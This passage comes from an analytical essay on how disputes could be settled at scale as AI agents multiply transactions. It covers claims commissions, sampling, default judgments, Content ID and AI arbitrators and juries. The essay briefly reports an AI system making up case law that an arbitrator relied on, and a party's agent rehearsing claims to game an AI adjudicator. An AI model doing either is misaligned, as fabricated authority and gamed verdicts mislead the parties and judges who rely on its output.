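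Property registries could copy the use of brokers more easily than price bands. A country could let AI agents sell land only through licensed firms that check each seller's authority and post collateral against mistakes. A victim of forgery would then have a solvent firm to claim against, even if nobody found the forger. The firms would charge for this, and some would refuse customers whose agents looked risky. They would also have to know whom each agent acted for, which would rule out anonymous agents. If an agent holds tokens in its own wallet and trades directly with other agents, no broker has to restore what a thief takes.

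Collateral can cover only a limited number of simultaneous failures. Other firms could rescue Knight because only Knight ran the faulty code. If twenty brokers had relied on the same AI model and it had failed in the same way at all of them, together they could have lost more than $9 billion in 45 minutes, and the firms best placed to organise a rescue might have been among them.

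## Ways to settle many claims with few human decisions

Stock exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades with one decision in 2010 because they looked only at the price. Claims about injuries, wages, debts and copyright depend on more facts, but institutions also settle those in bulk. They decide similar claims as a group, let a claim succeed or fail automatically when one side doesn't respond, or help people settle so that few claims need a ruling. Premise 3 begins with the claim that such procedures can't close the gap. Whether that's true depends on how far they lower the escalation rate, the share of disputes that need a human decision.

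### Deciding by category

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council set up the United Nations Compensation Commission to pay people, companies and governments for their losses. The commission received about 2.7 million claims for a total of $352 billion (Gaffey, 2022, *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council*). A judge who decides 500 cases a year would need 5,400 years to decide them all. The commission finished deciding them in 2005, after about 13 years, with 19 panels of experts and a staff that peaked at just over 300.

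Before anyone filed a claim, the Security Council had held Iraq liable and Iraq had accepted this. Nobody had to prove fault, which greatly reduced the number of decisions to make. The commission then fixed the amounts for some claims. A person who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait received $2,500 and a family $5,000, whatever the departure had cost them. There were separate categories for individual losses of up to $100,000, larger individual claims, companies and governments.

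A typical claim for a forced departure went through these steps:

1. A worker filled in a form and gave it to his own government, which sent claims to the commission in bulk.
2. Staff registered and coded the claim, and asked for corrections if something was missing.
3. A computer compared his details with records of people leaving, such as passenger lists and border records. A match was good evidence that he had left.
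4. Where the computer found no match, staff checked a sample of the claims by hand, and the panel applied the result to the rest of the group.
5. The panel recommended awards for a whole batch, and a council of governments approved them. Nobody could appeal.
6. The commission sent the money to the worker's government, which had six months to pass it on.

Sampling saves so much work because the number of claims people must check hardly depends on the size of the group. Suppose 10,000 claims have no match, staff check 400 chosen at random, and 92% of those are genuine. The share of genuine claims in the whole group is then probably between 89% and 95%. Checking 400 random claims out of 10 million would give almost exactly the same precision.

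If the panel pays everyone $2,500, about 800 people (8%) will receive money they aren't owed. If it pays everyone $2,300, the total will be correct, though no one will receive the correct amount. Checking each remaining claim would save an average of $200 per claim (8% of $2,500), so on cost alone it makes sense only if a check costs less than that. The commission's total running costs came to about $158 per claim, but most claims got far less than an individual review.

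About 1.5 million claims succeeded, for a total of $52.4 billion. The two categories the commission processed in bulk, departures and smaller losses, made up almost 99% of the successful claims but only 16% of the money. Panels reviewed nearly all the others one by one, but they saved work by settling common legal questions in the first batch and applying the answers to later batches.

Gaffey calls the error rate very low. An investigation found about $83 million in duplicate and excessive awards across 30,000 claims, and the commission eventually wrote off $30 million, about 0.26% of what individuals received. But that figure leaves out people paid for losses they never had, and people whose genuine claims failed and who could not appeal.

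The commission was also slow. It took until September 2000, ten years after the invasion, to finish paying the departure and smaller-loss claims that had been filed on time, and it made its last payment in January 2022. Much of the delay was due to a lack of money, because the fund depended on a share of Iraq's oil exports, and that share fell from 30% to 5% and at one point to nothing. Claimants received no interest. These methods handled a huge volume of claims, but they could not have helped anyone who needed an asset frozen within a week.

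### Extrapolating from sample trials

American judges have tried deciding a sample of claims and applying the results to the rest in ordinary lawsuits, with mixed success. In *Cimino v. Raymark*, Judge Robert Parker had 2,298 asbestos cases in one Texas court. He calculated in 1990 that trying them all would take six and a half years, even at 30 cases a month. Instead, he sorted the plaintiffs into five groups by disease, had juries decide what 160 of them should receive, and planned to award each of the others the average for their group.

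A federal appeals court rejected the plan in 1998, after the six and a half years had already passed. Under Texas law, each plaintiff had to prove that the defendant's product had caused his own illness and how much harm he had suffered, and the Constitution entitled the defendant to have a jury decide those questions. The sample juries had decided only whether 160 people were ill from asbestos and the extent of their harm, not whose product had caused their illnesses.

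The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a claim that the company had discriminated against about 1.5 million women in pay and promotion. The lower court had suggested trying a sample of the claims, then multiplying the share that succeeded by the average award and by the number of women. The Supreme Court disapproved of this "Trial by Formula" because Wal-Mart had a right to argue that it had a lawful reason for paying a particular woman less, and a procedural rule for group lawsuits couldn't take that defence away. The women also couldn't point to a common policy, since local managers had made most of the decisions.

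But in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court allowed workers to use an average to prove their unpaid time. More than 3,000 workers at a pork plant in Iowa wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear, which Tyson hadn't recorded. An expert timed 744 recordings and found averages of 18 minutes a day in some departments and about 21 in another. The jury awarded $2.9 million. The Supreme Court let the award stand because each worker could have used the same study if he had sued alone. The average made up for Tyson's missing records without taking away any defence the company would have had against a single worker.

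The courts' objection is about rights, so it holds even when averages are more accurate than trials, as they sometimes are. Suppose the right awards within a group of asbestos victims typically differ from the group's average by $100,000, but juries are erratic and typically miss the right award by $300,000. An individual trial will then be wrong by about $300,000, while the average of 50 sample verdicts will be wrong for a typical victim by only about $110,000, because the juries' errors mostly cancel out. If the two figures were reversed, with varied victims and consistent juries, individual trials would be far more accurate, so the method suits groups of similar claims.

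AI agents might produce many such claims. If a faulty update makes a million copies of one agent overpay for the same service, the cases will be much more alike than the careers of 1.5 million women, and each agent's log could show how much it overpaid. With good logs, the court might not need an average, since a program could calculate each person's loss after one ruling on who was responsible. Contracts may prevent group claims, though. Many American companies make customers agree not to join them, and the Supreme Court has generally enforced such terms since 2011.

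### Letting silence decide

Online platforms save even more human work by deciding in advance who wins if one side doesn't respond. On eBay, a buyer whose parcel hasn't arrived opens a case, and the seller has a few days to send a refund or proof of delivery. If he does neither, the buyer can ask eBay to refund her. Colin Rule, who ran the company's dispute system until 2011, has said it handled more than 60 million disputes a year, about 90% of them without involving eBay's staff.

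Card payments work in much the same way. A customer tells her bank that she didn't authorise a charge, or that the goods never came. The bank takes the money back from the shop's bank under a standard reason code, and the shop has a limited time to send evidence. If it doesn't, the customer keeps the money. If the two banks still disagree, the card network can rule on the case for a fee of several hundred dollars, so hardly anyone takes a $40 dispute that far. Shops also face penalties for too many of these chargebacks, which leads many to refund customers whose complaints they think are false.

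Both systems work because someone can reverse the payment. The stablecoin transfers that AI agents now use to buy data and computing have no built-in way to do this. Once a transfer is on the blockchain, the buyer's agent can complain to the seller, but there is no bank to take the money back.

YouTube's Content ID is the largest of these systems with recent published figures. A record label or film studio supplies a copy of its work, and software compares new videos with it. If a video matches, the claimant usually lets it stay up and collects the advertising money. Content ID produced 2.5 billion claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, on behalf of 4,454 rightsholders, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

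| Stage in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Disputes by uploaders | 12,840,608 |
| Disputes that uploaders won | about 8.7 million |
| Claims still contested at the last stage | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits | fewer than 107 |

The claimant is the first to rule on a dispute. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, the claimant can uphold the claim or release it, and the claim expires if the claimant does nothing for 30 days. YouTube counts both a release and an expiry as a win for the uploader. Uploaders who lose can appeal, and 75% of those who appealed won. If neither side gives way, YouTube puts the video back and the claimant has to sue.

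Nearly all claims are settled because one side doesn't respond. A claim stands if the uploader doesn't object, and it lapses if she objects and the claimant doesn't reply. Fewer than one dispute in 120,000 leads to a lawsuit.

### What a low dispute rate means

Uploaders disputed only 0.51% of claims, which could mean that the software is almost always right or that people who know it's wrong don't object. About 0.35% of all claims ended in a win for the uploader. If everyone with a good objection made it, the error rate would be about 0.35%, or slightly less, since some claimants with good claims presumably missed the deadline. If only one in ten of them objected, the error rate would be about 3.5%, or more than 80 million wrong claims in a year.

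YouTube's Content ID software probably makes fewer mistakes per claim than people do. In 2024 uploaders disputed 0.54% of the software's claims and 1.13% of the claims people made by hand, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Fear of objecting should deter uploaders about equally in both cases, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. However, the dispute rates don't show how many of the software's claims are wrong.

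The digital rights group EFF argues that fear is a large part of why so few uploaders dispute claims. Uploaders told EFF they worried that a dispute could escalate until they lost their channel, and most had nowhere else to take their audience. One music reviewer accepted every claim, and gave up most or all of his direct income from the videos, because disputing them would have taken months. EFF was responding to figures from 2021, when the dispute rate was also below 1%.

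Another explanation is that many uploaders may not dispute claims because they have nothing to lose. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* says that a claim usually affects the video and not the account, and somebody whose holiday film earns no advertising money may not care who would collect it. Uploaders object much more often when the video is taken down. They contested 9.9% of the removals that copyright owners requested through a public web form. But YouTube's reviewers thought more than 6% of those requests were probably false, so differences in accuracy may explain part of the gap. Checking a random sample of undisputed claims would give much better evidence of their accuracy than any count of disputes.

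Objecting doesn't always help. In October 2026 a year-old company called Media Nov Records, which posts many AI-generated videos on YouTube and sells an automated takedown tool, claimed to own a recording by the musician Samantha Shokin. The song was a 19th-century Bulgarian folk tune that nobody owns. YouTube removed the video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both her appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter, explaining that the video had no views, although it had 125,000.

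### Default judgments

Courts also rely on silence, with more at stake than advertising money. If someone sues Maria for a debt and she doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which orders her to pay without hearing any evidence from her. The creditor may then be able to take part of her wages. Courts in England and Wales issued 368,000 judgments between April and June 2026, and 94% were default judgments, Law Gazette (2026) reports. People defended 82,000 claims, and 12,000 went to trial. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports 571,250 new claims that quarter, so there was roughly one trial for every 48 new claims.

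Most defendants in American debt collection cases lose by default. Most of them probably owed the money, but some never learn that anyone has sued them, so it's dangerous to treat silence as consent. Default judgments are still a reasonable way to deal with people who know they have no defence, and without them anybody could avoid paying a debt by ignoring the lawsuit.

In New York City, a debt buyer, its lawyers and a firm that delivered court papers won tens of thousands of default judgments, which the court entered because the defendants had not responded. Many of the defendants said they had never been notified of the lawsuits. People who had lost their cases this way later sued, pointing to hundreds of records in which one person had supposedly delivered papers at two or more addresses at the same time. The companies agreed to pay $59 million.

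A court can rely more safely on a defendant's silence if it checks that the papers arrived, or asks the creditor for proof of the debt even when nobody objects. Both add work to each case. Changing who has to act can also help. On YouTube, a disputed claim lapses after 30 days unless the claimant responds, which puts some of the burden on the claimant, who is usually better organised than the uploader.

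AI agents could disrupt all of these systems, because an agent that reads its owner's post need never miss a deadline. If agents had defended half of the roughly 346,000 English default judgments in that quarter, the number of defended claims would have tripled to about 255,000. At the same trial rate, there would have been about 37,000 trials instead of 12,000. Many of the new defences would fail, and some claimants would drop weak cases once they expected a fight. Still, where few people object because they are busy, frightened or badly informed, more may do so once software can object for them at almost no cost. On YouTube, a rise in the dispute rate from 0.51% to 10% would mean about 250 million disputes a year.

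### British Columbia's online tribunal

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in British Columbia, Canada, in 2016, tries to reduce the number of rulings in a gentler way. It handles small claims of up to C$5,000, disputes between flat owners and their associations, and some claims about car accidents and intimate images. Most people use it entirely online and without a lawyer.

Someone whose builder has left a leaking roof starts with a free online questionnaire that explains the law and offers template letters. If that doesn't help, she files a claim, and she and the builder can negotiate on the tribunal's website. Next, a case manager tries to help them agree, and a tribunal member decides the case only if they can't. The decision is usually based on written evidence, and a court can enforce it.

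People used the questionnaire 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and about a quarter of those uses led to a claim, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*. The tribunal closed 6,928 disputes that year. The parties settled or withdrew 54% of them, and another 16% ended because someone didn't respond or broke the rules. Tribunal members gave a final decision in 23%. The tribunal rejected the rest, mostly because they were outside its powers.

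The 54% may overstate the system's success. The Civil Resolution Tribunal says many people withdraw because they've reached an agreement, but others may have lost patience. Its latest monthly figures list 378 disputes as withdrawn and only 48 as resolved by agreement. The same doubt applies to the three-quarters of questionnaire sessions that didn't lead to a claim. Some users will have solved their problem with a template letter, and some will have decided that C$800 wasn't worth pursuing.

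The tribunal has had more success with claims that defendants don't answer. Default and similar decisions fell from 39% of small claims in 2018/19 to 22% in 2024/25. Defendants can respond online for free, and those who never received the papers can ask the tribunal to cancel the decision. It granted 73 of the 83 requests it decided in 2024/25.

But it hasn't kept up with demand. New disputes rose by 66% in three years, and in 2024/25 the tribunal received 8,806 but closed only 6,928. The average time to resolve a dispute rose from 150 to 277 days in two years. The share of surveyed users who thought it handled their case in good time fell from 67% to 51%, although only 4% of those invited responded. By the latest monthly count it had 9,874 open disputes and was still receiving more than it closed. The tribunal blames its budget, and it does have only 18 members. But each dispute costs it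 C$2,109, and much of that pays for staff who help people avoid a ruling, so settlement saves judges' time partly by using staff time.

A tribunal that decides cases in writing may miss testimony it needs. In one case, the tribunal ordered a property owner to undo alterations, although the owner said the head of the association had approved them. A court sent the case back because the tribunal hadn't properly considered whether it needed to hear from the people involved. Such challenges are rare, with 33 applications in the whole year.

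### How far the escalation rate falls

The four systems with usable figures differ enormously.

| System | Disputes | Reached individual human decision | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024/25 | 6,928 closed | 1,598 final decisions | 23% |
| County courts, England and Wales, April–June 2026 | 571,250 new claims | 12,000 trials | 2% |
| UN Compensation Commission | 1.54 million successful claims | about 18,600 in the categories with mostly individual review | 1.2% |
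| Content ID, 2025 | 12.8 million disputes | fewer than 107 lawsuits | under 0.001% |

These shares aren't strictly comparable. For example, a tribunal member also signs each default decision, and a rightsholder's employee may look at a Content ID dispute. But the shares differ by too much for that to matter much. In the earlier example of a thousandfold rise in transactions, 2,000 judges could together decide a million of the 100 billion disputes a year, or at most one in 100,000. Only Content ID's share is lower, because it lets claimants rule on their own claims and relies on uploaders to give up.

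Sampling could be a more respectable way to reduce the work to a million decisions. If the 100 billion disputes fell into 2,500 groups of very similar claims, judges could decide 400 from each group and apply the results to the rest. This is plausible for small purchases by agents that run on a few models and keep good logs, and the claim that such procedures can't close the gap looks wrong. Sampling would need a change in American law, or claimants and companies that agree to the method in advance. It would also need somebody who can pay everyone, as Iraq's oil fund did, or a platform that controls the money.

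Some people in those groups would receive too much or too little, and most would never get to tell anyone what happened to them. Settlements and defaults also produce no reasoned ruling for later claimants to rely on, so the same question can come up repeatedly without being answered. Hardly anyone would mind this for a 30-cent payment, but people would mind much more about a job or a home, and those claims are also less alike.

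If the forged credential in Maria's claim to her building plot had been used in forty sales, one ruling could settle that it was forged and avoid 39 more hearings on that point. Someone would still have to look at each plot separately to find out who was living there and whether the last buyer had been careless, and then decide who should get the land.

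## AI adjudicators and how well they decide

Bulk procedures can't decide who should get Maria's plot, so according to premise 3 an AI system would have to. An AI system could help a judge with research, draft a ruling that a person checks and signs, or issue the ruling without anyone checking it first. Only the third option removes the human limit on the number of cases, because in the other two somebody still has to read the file.

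### Helping a judge

*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites a survey of 112 US federal judges. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool for work, but only 22% used one daily or weekly. About 20% banned AI in their chambers.

The tools can save a lot of time on research. In 2010 Justice Stephen Breyer added a 43-page appendix to a Supreme Court dissent, listing federal officials who could be fired only for good cause. His staff probably needed days to compile it. A Stanford system called STARA repeated the search in under an hour. It found 93% of the officials on his list and at least eight more who seemed to belong there.

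Newer general-purpose models can do similar work without special software. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 whether a federal agency had properly answered objections to a change in its rules, which had drawn 88,800 public comments. In 18 minutes the model downloaded more than 500,000 words of the comments and wrote a memo with accurate page references. However, it may have missed important objections because it looked at only the top ten results of each search, and a judge who read only the memo would not have known about that limit.

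In a test based on a real appeal about TikTok, Ho and Martin put a false account of an earlier case into a question. The model accepted the account and based its reasoning on it. This is a serious weakness in a courtroom, where each side has a reason to describe earlier cases in its own favour.

Even a perfect AI assistant would have a limited effect on how many cases a judge could decide. If research and drafting took up 60% of her time and AI did all of it instantly, she could decide two and a half times as many (1/0.4). To decide more, she would have to spend less time on each case's hearings and evidence and on making up her mind.

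### Drafting for a person to sign

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs arbitrations, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The tool now takes commercial cases too. The AAA built it with the consultancy McKinsey and trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) describes the process.

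Suppose a roofer says a builder owes him $40,000, and the builder replies that the roof leaks.

1. Both sides must agree to use the tool. Otherwise they get an ordinary arbitration.
2. Each side uploads its arguments and evidence, and the AI system summarises them. If the summary gives the wrong completion date, the roofer can correct it.
3. The system writes an account of the whole dispute, with a timeline and a list of the main issues. Both sides can comment on it for the arbitrator.
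4. The system analyses each issue, such as whether bad workmanship caused the leak. The arbitrator sees this analysis, but the roofer and the builder don't.
5. The system drafts an award. The arbitrator changes whatever she thinks is wrong, then signs and issues it. The two sides see only her final version.

The roofer can therefore correct a wrong date, but he can't object to a bad inference about the leak until it's in a binding award. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the human arbitrator is responsible for catching such mistakes.

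The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says early results show that cases using its AI arbitrator finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. The *AI Arbitrator* page doesn't say how many cases these figures come from, or how often arbitrators changed the AI's drafts. The AAA has also projected that a typical case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a much bigger time saving of 40–50%. The parties chose the tool for simple disputes, so the results may not carry over to harder ones.

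If the arbitrator spent 25% less time on each case, she could handle a third more cases (1/0.75). If she spent 45% less, matching the largest cost saving the AAA advertises, she could handle about 1.8 times as many. Reductions of this size would help a court handle a 55% rise in claims, but not a thousandfold rise. A judge who works 1,700 hours a year and decides 500 cases spends about 3.4 hours on each. With a thousand times as many cases, she would have about 12 seconds for each, less than the minute or so that the mortgage employee Jeffrey Stephan spent on each document he signed.

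Simple Justice's *Will AI Arbitrators Work?* (2025), a post on a lawyer's blog, also warns that most of the speed may be lost if a person has to review the AI's work, and that if the reviewer is too lazy to do so, the AI is really deciding the case. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) adds that people tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, a habit known as automation bias.

An arbitrator's review of drafts can reduce errors or add to them, depending on how well she does it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of drafts are wrong. If she corrects 60% of those and introduces errors into 2% of the good ones, 5.8% of her awards will be wrong. If she corrects only 10% of the bad drafts and still introduces errors into 2% of the good ones, the figure rises to 10.8%, slightly worse than the 10% she would get by signing every draft unread.

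A signature on a decision doesn't prove that anyone checked it. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award in a dispute over about C$1.2 million in payments to a care home. The arbitrator had dismissed the claim because it came long after a 90-day deadline. The court found that an AI system had made up the cases and legal commentary central to his reasoning. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the court allowed arbitrators to use AI but not to hand over the decision itself. The parties had to choose a new arbitrator, who might still find that the claim was too late.

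Drafting tools may save more human time by preventing cases than by speeding them up. According to the American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction of the outcome. If the roofer and the builder got the same prediction, they might settle. But the same kind of tool could help a party game an AI adjudicator by letting it rehearse far more often than it could before a human judge. The roofer's agent could rewrite his claim a thousand times, test each version on the simulator and file the one that does best.

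### Deciding without a person

Internet Court is an open standard designed to resolve disputes between AI agents without a human arbitrator. A group of 27 companies, led by the foundation behind the blockchain project GenLayer, launched it on 10 July 2026. Most of what is known about it comes from those companies. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) describes the plan and discloses a business link to one of the firms it mentions.

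Suppose one AI agent buys a market report from another for $200, on terms written in ordinary language. The buyer puts the money in escrow, where software holds it until the deal is done, but then complains that the report leaves out half the companies it was supposed to cover. In GenLayer's system, several computers called validators, which run large language models, consider the complaint and reach a verdict. The software can then pay the $200 to the winner. A contested case can go to a bigger panel, with up to 1,500 validators and a verdict within minutes, according to an episode description from the podcast Unchained. The interview seems to predate the system's full launch, so these figures describe GenLayer's design rather than results from decided cases.

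A quick verdict would make escrow much cheaper. The companies compare their system with American civil cases, which they say take 344 days on average. If the money could otherwise earn 10% a year, locking up $1 million would cost about $94,000 for 344 days and about $2 for ten minutes.

It isn't clear what legal force these verdicts have. Courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under a treaty called the New York Convention, which refers to awards "made by arbitrators". Akin Gump warns that even the AAA's awards might face a challenge on this ground, although a person signs them. A verdict from a panel of language models would be easier to challenge. The winner may not need a court, since the software has already paid her, but the loser could still sue for the money back. If many losers sued and some won, human judges would again have a queue of cases from agents.

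Escrow also covers only money that somebody set aside in advance. GenLayer's chief executive, Albert Castellana, says he had the idea after a company he ran lost $150 million because a custodian misplaced two digital keys. An AI jury could have decided within minutes who was to blame, but it could not have recovered the keys, and the custodian probably wouldn't have put $150 million in escrow. Maria would have a similar problem, because she never agreed to let Internet Court decide who owns her plot, and a forger has no reason to put money in escrow. Private AI adjudicators could therefore take over many contract disputes, but disputes between strangers over land would stay with the state unless lawmakers gave an AI system the power to decide them.

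### Recording what an agent agreed to

To decide a contract dispute, an adjudicator has to know what the contract was and who agreed to it, which is harder when an AI agent made the deal. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The customer has approved a budget, but not each choice the agent makes within it. If the agent picks a hotel that gives no refunds and the customer then falls ill, the hotel will say she agreed to its terms, and she will say she never saw them.

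In an April 2026 paper on this problem, Bridget McCormack, then head of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and the law professor David Hoffman argue that online shopping became reliable because a person was there to consent and take responsibility. Courts will apply the same doctrines to agents that act much faster and with much less human involvement, and McCormack and Hoffman expect the results to be expensive and hard to predict. According to the AAA's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they want the companies that build agents to help design better rules now instead of waiting for lawsuits. The AAA sells dispute services to such companies and would benefit if they took this advice, but the holiday example suggests that the problem is real.

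In another paper, McCormack and the technology executive David Fischer list what a court would need to know about an agent's deal. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* summarises their four questions:

- Who is ultimately behind the action?
- On whose behalf is that person or company acting?
- What did the parties agree to?
- What authority did the agent have, and where did it end?

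The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard from June 2026, is meant to provide some of the answers. It records the terms the seller offered and the agent accepted, and holds expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. The record would show whether the hotel had disclosed its refund policy, but the parties could still dispute whether the instruction "book a holiday for under $3,000" included permission to give up refunds, unless the customer had approved that choice herself.

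Asking people for approval also takes their time, but probably not too much. In the earlier example of a thousandfold rise in transactions, each person's share was about 340 a day. If the protocol stopped 1% of them, each person would have to approve three or four purchases a day. At 20%, that would rise to 68, and most people would soon stop reading the requests.

### How well AI systems apply the law

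AI adjudicators might follow clear legal rules better than human judges. Kolt cites two experiments in which the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave AI models cases that real judges had decided in earlier studies.

*Judge AI* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a simulated appeal by someone convicted of war crimes. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was, which should not have mattered legally, and in whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The 31 American federal judges in the original study responded to sympathy but little to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had done. Posner and Saran then tried various prompts to make it behave more like the judges, without success.

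*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a lawsuit over a car accident, taken from an earlier study of 61 federal judges. The main question was which state's law applied. In some versions the law was a firm rule, and in others it was a flexible standard, which leaves more room for judgement. About half of the judges gave the legally correct answer, while GPT-5 gave it every time.

Each experiment used variations on a single case, so even hundreds of perfect answers are evidence about only one legal problem. The judges also worked under time pressure on invented cases in which nobody could get hurt. And some people would defend a judge who bends the law for a sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran call the models formalist, which they mean partly as praise and partly as criticism. But most owners of registered property probably want a formalist judge, because they need to know in advance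 who owns what.

AI models have also done well on written legal questions. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the best model now gets nearly 89% right. Ho and Martin also describe a study in which contract law professors compared answers from AI models with answers from other professors, without knowing which was which. The professors preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time. They rated 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with nearly 40% of one professor's answers.

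Consistency is a bigger problem. Judges often have to decide the ordinary meaning of words, such as whether an electric scooter is a "vehicle". In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the law professor Jonathan Choi asked models questions of this kind. He found that the answers depended heavily on the model and the wording of the question, and that leading models were poor at matching what ordinary people thought the words meant. Ho and Martin mention another experiment in which models predicted the common meaning of a phrase about as well as judges did, so the evidence on accuracy is mixed. Both results could be true if the models do well with one wording and badly with another.

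Small inconsistencies add up when there are many cases. Suppose 90% of wordings lead a model to rule for the tenant in a certain kind of dispute, and the other 10% for the landlord. If two tenants with identical claims describe them differently, they'll get different results 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A court could fix the wording of its own question, or ask it in a hundred ways and take the most common answer. But it can't fix the wording of the tenants' claims, and a well-advised landlord would learn which phrases work. Human judges are inconsistent too, as the car accident case shows, but litigants can't quickly test a thousand phrasings on them.

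### How well AI systems judge evidence

Most disputes involve clear law but unclear facts. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a large Chinese study, tests whether AI can decide such disputes. It uses 6,000 real cases between buyers and sellers on a shopping platform, where seventeen volunteer jurors review the evidence in each case and vote. Finding enough volunteers usually takes several days, which prompted the study.

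In one case, a seller had a video of a vacuum cleaner charging normally before the sale. The buyer had a video of the vacuum when it arrived, with a flashing light and a battery at 2%. The jurors believed the buyer. The average case has 14 pictures and about one video, and much of this evidence is irrelevant.

| Decider | Share of verdicts matching the human jury |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59% |
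| Gemini 3 Pro | 64% |
| Always choosing the seller | about 63% |
| Panel of AI jurors | 73% |

Sellers win 62.6% of cases, so a program that always ruled for the seller would do about as well as the best single model. Models given the pictures did slightly worse on average than models given only the text (53% against 56%), apparently because they handled the extra evidence badly.

These models date from late 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. The test also measures agreement with a crowd, not correctness. If the volunteers split nine to eight, another seventeen people could easily have reached the opposite verdict, so no adjudicator could match every verdict. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model that can pass a law exam can also settle factual questions, such as whether a vacuum cleaner was broken when it arrived.

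Better procedure helped a lot. Sun and colleagues started with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, which matched 54% of verdicts in the cases they used for development. Giving it the platform's rules raised this to 59%. Making it identify the main point of dispute first, then look at the evidence and weigh both sides, raised it to 64%. When the model could choose one piece of evidence at a time and examine it closely, it reached 67%, more than the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro managed without these steps.

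### Why more AI jurors may not help

The researchers then replaced the single AI juror with seventeen, which might have been expected to help enormously. According to a very old argument for juries, a group is usually right more often than its members, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose five people each decide a yes-or-no question and are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

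*10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%.*

If all five always make the same mistakes, their errors are perfectly correlated, and the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as each member. The votes also become much less informative. A unanimous verdict is right about 99.9% of the time when jurors err independently, but when they share every mistake, every verdict is unanimous and one in five is wrong. If Maria lost five to nothing, she couldn't tell from the score whether the jurors' errors were independent.

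Real AI juries probably fall somewhere between voting independently and voting as a block. If jurors vote as a block in half of all cases and independently in the other half, five jurors will be right about 87% of the time. Using 1,500 jurors, as GenLayer's biggest panels could, raises this only to 90%, because the extra jurors don't help when they all vote together.

In the shopping experiment, one AI juror matched 67% of the human verdicts. Seventeen independent jurors of that quality should have matched about 93%, but the actual panel matched 70%, rising to 73% when the researchers also gave it guidelines drawn from past cases. All seventeen jurors ran on the same Google model, with different invented personalities, and read one another's reasons between votes.

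Besides the shared model, differences in how hard the cases are also help explain this. A blurry photograph, for example, will mislead human jurors together too. Seventeen separate models would therefore also have fallen short of 93%, though probably by less. Sun and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

In close cases, which the human jurors had decided by eleven votes to six, the AI panel agreed with the humans only 37% of the time before discussion, worse than a coin toss. Discussion raised agreement by about nine percentage points. Majority voting lowers accuracy when jurors are more likely to be wrong than right. If five independent jurors are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

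In a sample of 100 cases, the AI jury of seventeen processed about 620,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per case, 74 times as many as a single copy of the same model answering once. At a hypothetical price of 20 cents per million tokens, that comes to about 12 cents per case, which would be cheap for a dispute over a vacuum cleaner but expensive for one over a 30-cent payment.

Kolt calls the wider danger of relying on a few underlying models a "legal monoculture". The system that drafts a law, the system that applies it and the agents that wrote the contract might then all use the same model, with the same values and blind spots. If they all misread a clause in the same way, the losing party might be the only one to notice.

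A monoculture can also be unfair by concentrating its mistakes on one group. Suppose 2,000 human judges decide a million cases and get 5% wrong. Their 50,000 mistakes will hurt different groups, since some judges are too kind to tenants and others too kind to landlords. If one AI model gets 2% of the same cases wrong, it will make only 20,000 mistakes, but they might all hurt the same people, such as tenants who write in a language the model reads poorly. However, a developer who finds that flaw can correct it everywhere at once, which no one can do with 2,000 judges.

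The developer has considerable power in such a system, even unintentionally. Ho and Martin point out that a model's reading of a word depends on choices about training data that the company doesn't disclose. AI companies also appear in court. Ho and Martin want courts to stop vendors from giving judges a different version of a product, and they recall that Uber once showed police regulators a fake version of its app that displayed cars that never arrived.

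Courts could reduce correlated errors by using models from different developers, though some would remain because developers train on much of the same text. A court could give two models a set of cases with known answers and measure how often both are wrong. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in 4% of cases. If both are wrong in 15% of cases, the second model would catch only a quarter of the first one's mistakes.

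## What it means to verify that a right was respected

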